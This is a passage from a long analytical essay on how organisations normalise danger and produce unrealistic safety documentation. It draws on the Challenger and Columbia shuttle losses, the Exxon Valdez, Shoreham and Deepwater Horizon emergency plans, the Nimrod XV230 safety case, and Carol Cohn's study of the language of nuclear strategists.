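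The constraint was also on the wrong joint. It appeared in the report on the nozzle joint but not in the report on the field joints, which had no dependable backup and one of which later failed on *Challenger*. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why. He answered that the old, weaker leak test had missed a bad ring in the nozzle and that the field joints already got the stronger test. That plausibly explained the nozzle failure, but the erosion limit for the field joints assumed that the first ring would seal, and NASA had just seen a ring fail to seal.

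Marshall was required to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme office in Houston but didn't. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the erosion problems in the tracking system, although its engineers were still working on a solution. Brian Russell of Thiokol, who drafted the request, understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. When the commission asked why he would close an unsolved problem, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 somebody marked the erosion problems as closed. Mulloy called this a clerical error and said he had rejected the request. The constraint didn't come up at the review for *Challenger*, which launched on 28 January without a waiver.

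The night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, and their managers overruled them. In discussing temperature, the managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed one, because field joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or colder but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding all four of the coldest flights among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F. According to the Rogers Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the O-rings' recent history or the engineers' original advice.

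### How a warning becomes a baseline

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) explains this history as a cycle she calls the normalization of deviance. When a sign of danger appears, such as a burnt O-ring, NASA officially acknowledges it, for instance by opening a problem report. Engineers study the damage, and if they can explain it and estimate its limits, they recommend flying. Managers then record the risk as acceptable and the shuttle launches. If it returns safely, the damage they accepted becomes the standard for judging the next anomaly.

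The joint's record fits this well. In 1977 the designers expected no damage. By 1984 NASA accepted some erosion of the first ring, in early 1985 it accepted soot getting past that ring, and by that summer it was flying after a first ring had failed completely. Tests and calculations supported each decision, and the engineers could always point to something similar that had turned out fine. But they were comparing each flight with the last few, so nothing limited how far they could drift from the original design.

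In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she was looking for an organisation that broke its own rules, and that NASA's managers seemed at first to be amoral and calculating. But when she closely examined the three most controversial apparent violations, she found that they were "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). For example, the commissioners had thought the waivers were reckless exceptions, but they were part of the normal procedure.

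If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement wouldn't have saved *Challenger*, because people who followed the rules perfectly would have produced much the same paperwork. People do seem to have bent the rules in places, though. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, any open problem with a critical part was a launch constraint until it was solved or there was good reason to think it wouldn't happen on the next flight. In 1984 Marshall expected more erosion but argued that it would be harmless and declared that there was no constraint, which on a plain reading was against the letter. The failure to tell Houston about the 1985 constraint was a clearer breach. These lapses don't refute Vaughan, because she needs to show only that people mostly followed the rules, but they do make her finding less tidy than it can sound in summary.

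### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The main rival explanation is that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. In this model, decision-makers weigh costs and benefits, and self-interest, money or politics leads them to do wrong deliberately.

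NASA was trying to fly more often every year. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president in writing that if a field joint had the same problem as the nozzle joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether it held, and the result could be "loss of human life". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors, though he admitted he hadn't told "the right people". In an August briefing, Marshall and Thiokol told NASA headquarters both that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical" and that it was safe to keep flying. Feynman described this pattern as "a kind of Russian roulette".

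Vaughan rejects that description. People playing Russian roulette know there is a bullet in the gun, but the officials who approved the launch didn't know the joint's recent history. Mulloy and his colleagues knew much more, but they testified that they still expected the second ring to work in most cases. Their testimony is hard to dismiss as an excuse, because Thiokol had been telling Marshall much the same thing in writing since at least 1984. Even a purely selfish manager had reason to be careful, since losing a shuttle would disrupt the schedule far more than a delay would.

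In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan was attributing to culture what was really managers using their power over engineers. This objection seems strongest for the final months, when people were still arguing about the risk, which makes "normalization" an odd word for it. Until 1984, most of the people involved, including engineers, seem to have believed the analysis. By the summer of 1985, some of the engineers who knew the joint best no longer believed it, and the night before the launch they said so and were overruled.

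*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission as concluding that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The two explanations differ over whether managers did know. Schedule pressure could matter in both, because it can affect how much proof people demand before they agree to stop, even if nobody consciously risks lives to meet launch dates.

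### Foam

Vaughan developed her theory from the *Challenger* case, so that case can't also test it. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* on 1 February 2003 is a better test. A piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Hot gas entered the hole when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven crew members died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that NASA first treated foam loss as a serious safety concern. The original requirements prohibited the external tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, whose heat shield was so delicate that a thumbnail could mark it. On *Columbia*'s first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to approve the flight if they had known how much debris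 would fall. Shuttles kept returning despite foam loss, which occurred on at least 65 of the 79 missions with photographs. In 1986 Aldrich cited foam damage to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

The largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand where the shuttle was attached to the tank. When NASA first noticed such a loss, in 1983, it opened an *In-Flight Anomaly*, which meant that somebody had to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, with no mention in the closing documents of correcting the foam loss. It had come to treat the loss as a maintenance matter, to be dealt with by repairs between flights.

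After another large loss of foam in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another decided that it was "not considered a flight or safety issue". By NASA's definitions, an accepted risk was a real threat, while something that wasn't a safety-of-flight issue posed no threat. An accepted risk was also supposed to be unlikely to happen again. The bipod ramp shed foam on about one in ten of the flights with good enough pictures to tell, so the foam loss didn't meet the definition of an accepted risk either.

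In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, a piece of foam about a foot long came off the bipod ramp and dented a ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as with every bipod loss NASA had noticed before. The programme's managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after *Columbia*'s return. At the review for the November flight, managers formally accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses.

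The known record gave them little reason for such confidence. NASA had noticed four bipod losses by then, none of them disastrous. Even if each loss had a 50 percent chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be about a 6 percent chance that all four would be harmless.

When cameras showed foam hitting *Columbia* in January 2003, engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers ended the attempt to get them from the military. The engineers had to show that the images were necessary, which was hard without seeing the damage. Their analysis reached managers in a slide briefing that made the uncertainty easy to miss. Managers also assumed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing, though the board later described a rescue or repair that might have worked.

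The classification seems to have made the images look less necessary, because a request to photograph foam damage would have seemed like a waste of effort to managers who had just agreed that foam wasn't dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says more cautiously that managers might have responded differently if they had treated the October strike as a more serious threat. It also blames the pressure on NASA to finish a section of the space station on time.

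The *Columbia* accident supports most of Vaughan's account, but the last step was more abrupt than her cycle suggests, because managers dropped their usual classification in a single meeting. The board's report is also not an entirely independent test of her account, because Vaughan testified to the board and then worked on the report.

### How strong is the wider evidence?

Researchers have since applied her idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and fire departments. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases and found 33 relevant papers on high-risk industries, excluding those only about the shuttle. Common themes included pressure to produce, leadership, workplace culture, badly designed procedures and a lack of bad consequences. For example, some anaesthetists disconnected monitors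 before patients were fully awake to get the operating room ready sooner. On some railway journeys, drivers passed so many warning signals that they treated them as routine.

The themes are plausible, but the evidence behind them is weak. The reviewers counted 21 papers that relied on secondary data and 13 others, seven of them case studies, which would make 34 in total. The reviewers did not use a formal tool to assess quality because they thought such tools don't suit conceptual papers, and only one person coded the texts. They describe their model of how the themes fit together as preliminary and untested.

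The search also introduced selection bias. It used terms such as "normalization of deviance", so it mostly found authors who already thought the idea was useful, and many of them started from accidents. Cases where accepting an anomaly did no harm mostly go uncounted, as do the accidents that regulators left out of their design rules.

In a 2013 paper cited by Sedlar and colleagues, Dillon and colleagues counted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions and found that reports declined over time before both accidents. They think people had stopped reporting familiar problems, though reports could also have declined because engineers had fixed some of them.

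Much of this literature also differs from Vaughan's findings at NASA because it concerns rule-breaking, such as a nurse skipping a check or a driver ignoring a signal, which a supervisor could in principle notice. NASA mostly accepted burnt rings through its official procedure, with calculations, reviews and signatures. The review gives some reason to think that people get used to taking shortcuts, but much less evidence on how often an organisation's own paperwork makes a growing danger look normal.

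## Emergency plans and safety cases written for outside readers

NASA's waivers and problem reports circulated mostly among people who worked on the shuttle. Emergency plans and safety cases also go to outsiders, such as regulators, judges and customers, who often have to approve the document before a dangerous activity can start. The writers have to work out how to prevent or limit a disaster and convince these readers that they have done so. If nobody has ever dealt with such a disaster, convincing readers can be much easier than finding a method that works.

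### Comparing an unknown disaster to a familiar one

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke argues that these unworkable plans, which he calls "fantasy documents", reassured people because they looked like evidence of control. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, published by the University of Chicago Press, he recalls finding in the public library of Valdez, where the Alaska oil pipeline ends, that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He later told a former oil worker that the plans he had been reading were like "fantasy documents".

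Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, thinks its key contribution is explaining how planners turn uncertainty into risk. Planners can estimate a risk if they know roughly how often something happens and how much harm it does. For an unprecedented disaster they know neither, so they look for a more common event that seems similar. For example, an electricity company that has restored power after many storms has trained crews, equipment lists and records of how long each job took. If it treats a reactor accident as a similar emergency, it can adapt its storm plan. The times and quantities in the new plan then look realistic, but they come from experience of a different event.

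Planners have to reason from what they know, and some of their knowledge of storms will also be useful in a reactor accident. Planning from storms fails when a reactor accident differs from a storm in a way that determines whether the plan works.

### The Alaska oil-spill plan

Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which seven oil companies owned, was responsible for the immediate response. Its 248-page plan from 1987 was about two-thirds maps and equipment lists.

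Alyeska's planners had described two spills, one of 4,000 barrels and one of 200,000. They included the larger one only because state regulators insisted, gave it about two pages, and wrote that they considered it "highly unlikely". They also reassured readers that most tankers using the port were American and that licensed masters or pilots steered them all. (The *Exxon Valdez* was an American ship with a licensed master.) Clarke, in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, a report based on ten days of fieldwork and about 20 interviews, compares their assumptions with what happened:

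| | Alyeska's large spill | *Exxon Valdez* |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Wind | 5 knots | Calm for two days, then 70 miles per hour |
| Arrival | Booms and skimmers within 5 hours | Full emergency crew after at least 14 hours |
| Coordination | No confusion between agencies | Officials reluctant to make big decisions alone |

A boom is a floating barrier, and a skimmer is a machine that collects oil from the surface. The planners assumed the same waves and currents for the small and large spills, but lighter winds for the large one. They expected to recover 65 percent of the oil in a large spill and leave 5 percent in the environment. Government scientists later estimated that crews recovered about 14 percent of the oil from the *Exxon Valdez*.

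The planners were even more optimistic about the small spill. They expected to recover 1,500 of the 1,600 barrels that reached the shore and to leave only 2.5 percent of the total behind. In his essay for the University of Chicago Press, Clarke gives these figures right after mentioning the planned response to a spill of 8.4 million gallons, so a reader could easily think they refer to that spill. He says the planners took assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them with little change to a large spill.

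Some people in Alaska thought the plan was basically sound and that Alyeska had carried it out badly. The barge that should have carried the booms was due for replacement. Workers had unloaded its 7,000 feet of boom, and reloading it delayed the barge by ten hours. An official who telephoned Alyeska's president about the spill said the president didn't believe him and went back to sleep. On this view, a faster response could have contained much of the oil while the sea was calm.

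Clarke replies that speed wouldn't have been enough. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into fine drops, but needed nearly 500,000. He also doubts that any amount of boom could have held such a large slick. The dispersant figure is good evidence that the plan could not have worked with the supplies Alyeska had, but Alyeska could have bought more, so it doesn't show that every plan would have failed.

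A more modest plan might have done some good, because it was possible to protect a few especially valuable places even if most of the oil could not be recovered. In the 4,000-barrel scenario, Alyeska was to protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay with booms within six hours. For several days after the real accident, no major organisation did so. Local fishers then pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out of the bay.

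### Evacuating Long Island

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) wanted to open a reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island. After Three Mile Island, a plant needed an approved plan for protecting people within about ten miles. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no evacuation plan could work there and refused to take part, and New York State supported the county. LILCO therefore set up its own emergency organisation, staffed by its employees and contractors. No company applying to run a power reactor had done this before.

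One dispute was about whether emergency workers would turn up. *Direct Testimony of Dr. Kai T. Erikson on Behalf of Suffolk County* drew on surveys of volunteer firemen and school bus drivers to address the conflict between a worker's duty to the public and the duty to protect a family. Erikson, a sociologist and the county's expert witness, called this role conflict. LILCO's witness, the disaster researcher Russell Dynes, reported that in more than 6,000 interviews his centre had not found anyone who abandoned an emergency job.

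Both kinds of evidence are limited, because people may not do what they say in a survey they would do, and the interviews were mostly about other kinds of disaster. Residents may react differently to radiation than to a storm. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and roughly 144,000 people left. A planner who expects only people in the official zone to leave could badly underestimate the traffic.

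LILCO tested its plan in an exercise on 13 February 1986. If a warning siren failed, drivers with loudspeakers were supposed to alert the neighbourhood. In three simulated failures they took 70, 78 and 90 minutes, and in the 90-minute case they had covered only about half the area by then. The Federal Emergency Management Agency considered these times excessive but classified the problem as one that did not affect public health and safety.

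The licensing judges were stricter about the exercise as a whole. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988), they found "fundamental flaws", mostly in communications. LILCO had given the public confusing and conflicting information and told journalists things that were wrong. It argued that a flaw was not fundamental if the company could readily fix it with training, equipment or simple changes to the plan. The judges disagreed, because a flaw that is easy to fix still leaves people unprotected until someone fixes it. LILCO could not have a full-power licence while the flaws remained.

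The company also had a legal problem that no exercise could solve. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Decision* on an earlier appeal, the judges had settled many planning questions in LILCO's favour in 1985 but had found that it lacked the legal authority to carry out important parts of the plan. In late 1987 the Commission amended its rules so that judges could presume that state and local officials would generally follow a utility's plan in a real emergency. That may have been a reasonable guess, but it allowed the plan to depend on officials who had refused to take part in it.

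After a second exercise, the Commission issued the licence in April 1989. By then LILCO had spent more than $5 billion and had agreed, six weeks earlier, to sell the plant to a state agency for one dollar (Lochbaum 2012, *Fission Stories #74*). Shoreham never operated commercially, so its evacuation plan was never tested in a real emergency.

Most readers of the Alaskan plan were sympathetic, but LILCO's plan faced opponents with lawyers and expert witnesses. The judges in the 1988 case heard 34 witnesses over four months, and the hearing revealed faults that LILCO had good reason to play down. Outside readers can therefore make a plan more honest, provided that some of them want to find its faults and have the power to delay the project.

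### Delivering the mail after a nuclear war

The US Postal Service began planning for nuclear attack in the 1950s. In 1959 it sent every post office a carton of emergency change-of-address cards and companion cards for telling relatives that the sender was safe. USPS's *The Postal Service's Role in Civil Defense during the Cold War* says that nobody used the cards, but that the Postal Service kept updating them and stocked them until 2018.

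By the early 1980s there was a 16-chapter manual. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (2)* (1982), the planners intended to recall retired mail carriers and check packages for radioactivity. An excerpt from the Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) says survivors were to fill out cards for the dead so that the post office could return their letters to the senders. At a congressional hearing, a postal official promised, "Those that are left will get their mail". TIME's *Americana* adds that first-class letters would go out even if people ran out of stamps.

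Guillén describes members of Congress asking who would be able to write letters or pay bills after a nuclear war. Parts of the plan did make sense for a smaller emergency. People displaced by a flood need their post, and postal trucks could have served as ambulances, which the Postal Service practised in 1956. The planners went wrong by assuming that a nuclear war would leave enough roads, fuel, records and healthy staff for something like the ordinary service to continue.

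### Do these plans have any effect?

Guillén mainly objects that Clarke wavers about what fantasy documents do. In some places Clarke seems to think they have no effect on how organisations behave, but towards the end of the book he argues that they make organisations less vigilant and less likely to learn. Guillén suspects the second view is right, but wanted Clarke to support it better.

The Alaskan evidence fits both views. Alyeska once had a team that worked only on oil spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team's members other main duties. The Coast Guard reduced its ability to monitor tankers. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the accident, he said it was impossible because "we have the perfect system". This looks like lower vigilance, but Clarke suggests it may have come from 12 years without a catastrophic spill. The managers might have cut the same costs if the plan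 had never existed.

To tell the difference, a researcher would need to compare spending on equipment and training before and after approval, and at similar organisations without a plan. Clarke doesn't have a comparison like this.

A plan can also increase danger without making anyone less careful, because it may lead a regulator to allow a project that it would otherwise have stopped. Drillers might watch their instruments as closely as ever on a well that would not have been drilled without the plan. Clarke's two accounts leave out this effect, which may be the most important one in the Gulf of Mexico.

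### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well destroyed the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had approved BP's regional spill response plan, which was dated June 2009 and was more than 500 pages long.

BP's planners considered a worst case in which an exploratory well released 250,000 barrels a day, about four times as much as Macondo did. But their planned response was unrealistic, because they claimed that BP's contractors had equipment that could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day.

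Part of the explanation is how federal rules calculated recovery capacity. A company multiplied a skimmer's hourly pumping rate by 24, then took 20 percent of the result to allow for bad weather, darkness and other problems. A skimmer that could pump 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counted as 4,800 barrels a day. Even with this 80 percent reduction, the calculation did not account for how quickly the skimmer could reach the oil.

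Suppose that boats pull a boom with an opening 100 metres wide through a slick a tenth of a millimetre thick, at one knot (1,852 metres an hour). The oil they meet each hour is:

1,852 m × 100 m × 0.0001 m ≈ 18.5 cubic metres ≈ 116 barrels

In 12 hours of daylight they would meet about 1,400 barrels, even if they never left the slick. A bigger pump wouldn't help, because oil in the open sea spreads too thin for the pump to be the limit. Pump size may matter in a small harbour spill, where the oil can stay thicker.

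The government estimated that the well released 4.9 million barrels of oil, though a federal court later settled on 4 million. Skimmers recovered about 3 percent of the government's total, or around 1,700 barrels a day, which was less than half of one percent of the capacity BP had claimed. The comparison with claimed capacity is slightly unfair, because skimmers could not have collected more oil than the well released, and crews burned some of the oil and treated some with dispersant. Still, 3 percent is a very low share of the oil released.

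While the oil was still flowing, Clarke defined a successful response as one that recovered 20 percent of the oil, and predicted that BP would fail, as every earlier response on open water had. He was clearly right about the oil that reached the sea. But BP also captured about 17 percent at the well, which brought the total to about 20 percent. This was the most effective way of recovering oil, and it relied mostly on equipment that engineers designed or adapted during the emergency.

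The plan also contained embarrassing mistakes. BP listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. It named walruses and seals among the animals a spill might harm, although neither lives in the Gulf. A web address given for a spill contractor led to a Japanese entertainment site. The national commission that investigated the disaster found that BP had copied material from government websites, apparently without checking whether it applied to the Gulf. Other big oil companies had nearly identical plans, prepared by the same firm.

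These errors did not make the skimmers any less effective. But anyone at BP or the regulator who had read the wildlife pages with moderate care would have noticed the walruses, so probably nobody read them that carefully.

The Minerals Management Service had also approved BP's exploration plan in April 2009 without a detailed environmental review. It used an exemption that the National Environmental Policy Act allows for types of project that don't normally have significant effects, and relied on broader studies of drilling in the Gulf. In one of them, it put the most likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels, about a thousandth of what the Macondo well released. BP's response plan dealt with a much bigger spill, but in it BP claimed it could recover all the oil. Nobody therefore had to describe what a very large spill would do if most of the oil stayed in the water.

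In a May interview with Grist (2010), Clarke asked what oil executive could go on television and admit that nothing much could be done about a big spill in the open sea. A month later, Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, came close to admitting this when he told Congress that the industry was not well equipped to deal with such spills and therefore concentrated on preventing them. That position is sensible, but the companies had not stated it so plainly in the plans they gave the regulator.

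### How a safety case works

A spill plan describes what people will do after an accident, whereas a safety case argues that a system is safe enough. Its writers start with a claim about a particular system used for a particular purpose, then divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence.

For the chemical tank in the first section, the main claim might be that the tank is safe enough to store this liquid at this site. The team would then need to show that it had looked for hazards thoroughly and dealt with each one it found. For the sticking valve, the team might argue that the tank is very unlikely to overflow because a second valve shuts automatically. Its evidence could include test results for both valves and a drawing showing that they don't share a power supply.

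A reviewer can question this argument at several points. The tests might have used clean water instead of the real liquid. Both valves might depend on the same level gauge, so a broken gauge would disable both. Or the team might have missed a hazard. A hazard log lists what the team found, but in a safety case the team must give reasons to believe the list is complete and the controls are good enough.

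Regulators like safety cases because no rulebook can anticipate every design. The organisation that knows the system best has to explain why it is safe, and the regulator checks the explanation. This also gives a great deal of influence to the people seeking approval. Britain extended the requirement to write safety cases to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, and some AI developers have begun to write them too.

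### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft with the serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in his October 2009 report that fuel had probably reached a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. The duct ran through a bay beside one of the fuel tanks, and the danger had existed for decades.

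The Nimrod had a safety case, which was meant to find this kind of hazard. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on it between 2001 and 2004 for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems presented the work as complete, although it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained. A careful reader could have found the statuses in the company's detailed reports, but according to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading them.

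The hot duct was hazard H73. BAE Systems had written that a fuel leak was "Improbable" based on in-service data, although the Nimrod fleet was leaking fuel dozens of times a year. When the ministry's team later dealt with the unfinished hazards, it rated H73 "Tolerable", which might have been reasonable if a fuel leak had been improbable.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as a way of documenting what they already believed. He thought a proper analysis would have identified the danger and that the case had been the best chance of preventing the accident. This is plausible, since an engineer who knew about the leaks and inspected the duct would have had good reason to worry. But the ministry would still have had to stop using the duct or pay to modify an aircraft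 it planned to retire.

### Looking for evidence of safety

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer discussed in the first section, thinks the Nimrod case illustrates a more general problem. In a 2011 paper on safety cases, she argues that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. She would have engineers look instead for ways the system could cause an accident. On the Nimrod, they would have asked where fuel could meet a hot surface, and a list of past leaks would have been an obvious thing to check.

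Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. A good safety case includes the search for hazards that Leveson wants, and it sets out its reasoning so that other people can challenge it. Rules and standards also rest on arguments, but engineers often don't write those arguments down. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask writers to look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand.

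Defenders of safety cases are right that a written argument is easier to criticise than an unwritten one. But people can list weak objections to their own argument and answer them all, and a good format doesn't ensure that a reviewer reads the document. Leveson's criticism is most convincing when the same team has to both find faults and get approval, and when a serious fault would delay a project that everyone around the team wants to finish.

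A related problem is safety analysis that would reassure people whether or not the system was safe. In a 2017 paper, Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander call this "probative blindness", meaning safety work that increases people's confidence more than its information justifies.

A simple calculation shows how little such work should count for. Suppose a manager believes there is a 90 percent chance that an aircraft is safe enough. The analysis gives a favourable result for 99 percent of safe aircraft, but also for 90 percent of unsafe ones. After a favourable result, the chance that the aircraft is safe becomes:

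(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.908

The manager should be barely more confident than before, however long the report is. If the analysis passed 90 percent of safe aircraft but only 20 percent of unsafe ones, the same calculation would give about 98 percent. The manager can't tell the two kinds of analysis apart from the favourable result alone. It would help to know how often the team had found a serious problem in earlier work, and what happened when it did.

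### Why organisations keep writing them

After Clarke gave a talk about fantasy documents to regulators and people from the oil industry, one of them quietly told him he was probably right, but "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something ...". Clarke told Grist that because the public needs energy, companies and regulators both have reasons to act as though the risks are controllable. A company that admitted it couldn't clean up a large spill would give its opponents a strong argument, and a regulator that accepted the admission would have to explain why it still allowed drilling.

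Michael Power, whose distinction between primary and secondary risk appeared in the first section, adds a reason that applies inside organisations. In a 2016 essay published by the LSE, he separates managing a risk from leaving a record for later checking. A surgical checklist can do both, since it helps the surgeon avoid mistakes and the hospital can keep it to show an investigator that the surgeon followed the procedure. Risk registers also serve both purposes, but people may come to pay more attention to the record. Power cites many studies suggesting that people work as hard at creating "defendable audit trails" as at managing the risk itself. He thinks this may increase the overall risk.

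Putting documentation ahead of repairs can be rational for an individual manager. A complete file offers some protection whether or not an accident happens, while a manager who spends the same week on an undocumented repair may get no credit if nothing goes wrong. Investigators can also learn a lot from good records, as they did after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, so abolishing the records would not obviously make anyone safer.

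Often the immediate reason for writing a safety plan is that work can't begin without one. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call such a document an "enabling device". Suppose a building contract requires an approved lifting plan before a crane can operate. A site manager copies the plan from an earlier job, changes the date and gets a signature. The crane can now start, although nobody has checked whether the ground will support it. The plan makes an unchecked assumption look like an established fact and lets people feel they have solved a problem they haven't addressed. The team may then spend its time keeping the plan up to date and forget to check the ground.

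BP's spill plan looks like a much larger example. BP needed an approved plan to drill, and the regulator approved it, apparently without testing whether the equipment could do what BP claimed. If the regulator had rejected the plan, BP might have bought better equipment or just rewritten the text, so an approval requirement changes the danger only if the regulator can tell which of these a company has done.

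Much of this is still theory. Hutchinson and colleagues describe their paper as theoretical, and Power says that the strength and effects of this concern with audit are "matters for empirical enquiry". Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complain that safety researchers have produced many methods and case studies but very few good tests of whether anything works. They say there is "little to no work" on whether safety cases make systems safer, although regulators in aviation, rail, oil and nuclear power use them or something similar. Neither sceptics nor defenders of safety cases can point to a good comparison of systems with and without them.

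The figures from Shoreham, the Gulf and the Nimrod show how far particular documents were from reality. Like the histories of excluded accidents and burnt O-rings, they don't show how common such failures are or what the organisations would have done without the documents. Rae and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on accidents and more time watching ordinary work. A researcher could, for example, follow a hundred safety plans from first draft to approval and count how many led anyone to change the equipment, the method or the decision to go ahead.

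## How technical language changes what people discuss

BP's spill plan and the Nimrod's safety case misled outside readers. Technical language can also mislead the experts who use it every day. They need short, agreed terms to do their work, but those terms can affect which facts they raise in a meeting and which ones they see as somebody else's job to deal with.

### A year among nuclear strategists

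In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons. The lecturers were American "defense intellectuals", civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government and worked out how to deter or fight a nuclear war. Cohn then spent a year at the university centre that studied these subjects. Her *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes how she attended lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. She liked many of the men she met, and wanted to know how decent people could discuss the deaths of millions so calmly.

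Part of her answer was their vocabulary:

| Term | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Countervalue attack | Destroying cities |
| Collateral damage | Usually, dead people |
| Clean bomb | A bomb that releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation |
| Surgically clean strike | A nuclear attack on weapons or command centres that supposedly harms little else |
| Reentry vehicle (RV) | A nuclear warhead |
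| Fratricide | One warhead destroying another from the same side |

Cohn also collected sexual, religious and domestic images. Submarine crews called the compartment that held their nuclear missiles "the Christmas tree farm", and an officer invited visitors to pat a missile. Cohn thought such images made the weapons seem smaller and safer, but she warned against using them to guess at anyone's motives.

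At first she asked questions in plain English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed the questions were. When she switched to terms such as "escalation dominance", they gave her long, detailed answers. But she found it harder to say what she thought. Nobody who wanted to be taken seriously used the word "peace", and the nearest expert term, "strategic stability", referred to the balance of weapons. The more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her, and she could go for days without thinking about the people it would kill.

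Her best example comes from a 1985 magazine article about a possible arms-control arrangement in which each side would have only single-warhead missiles. It would take about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles. An attacker who fires all of them destroys about 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. The article's author concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". But by then 1,000 nuclear bombs have exploded in the victim's country and none in the attacker's. The conclusion makes sense only if "worse off" means having fewer missiles.

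The calculation is still useful. If each missile carried ten warheads, one missile could destroy five of the other side's missiles in their silos, so both governments would have more reason to fire first in a crisis. Anyone trying to prevent a nuclear war needs to know this. The author's mistake was to draw a conclusion about countries from a correct statement about missiles.

### Could the strategists talk about victims?

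Cohn argues that this language could express the point of view of people who used nuclear weapons, but not that of their victims. She says it was "physically impossible" to voice her own concerns in it. This seems too strong, because government analysts could estimate the deaths from an attack. Her own footnotes cite official estimates that a "surgically clean" attack would kill between 2 million and 50 million people.

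Her evidence better supports the weaker claim that the strategists treated questions about victims as outside their field. She says they would have called the question of whether nuclear weapons really protected anyone separate, but not invalid. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, also describes the effect more mildly, as letting strategists put off facing the consequences of their work.

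It is also hard to know how much of this came from the vocabulary. Cohn's study is one person's account, she opposed American nuclear policy, and readers can't check most of the conversations because she doesn't name the speakers. She did report changes in her own thinking that she hadn't wanted, which makes them more believable. But those changes may have come from studying the subject all day, since people get used to most grim subjects that way. To separate the two effects, a researcher could teach the same material to two groups of students, one in technical terms and one in plain English, and compare the questions they later asked.

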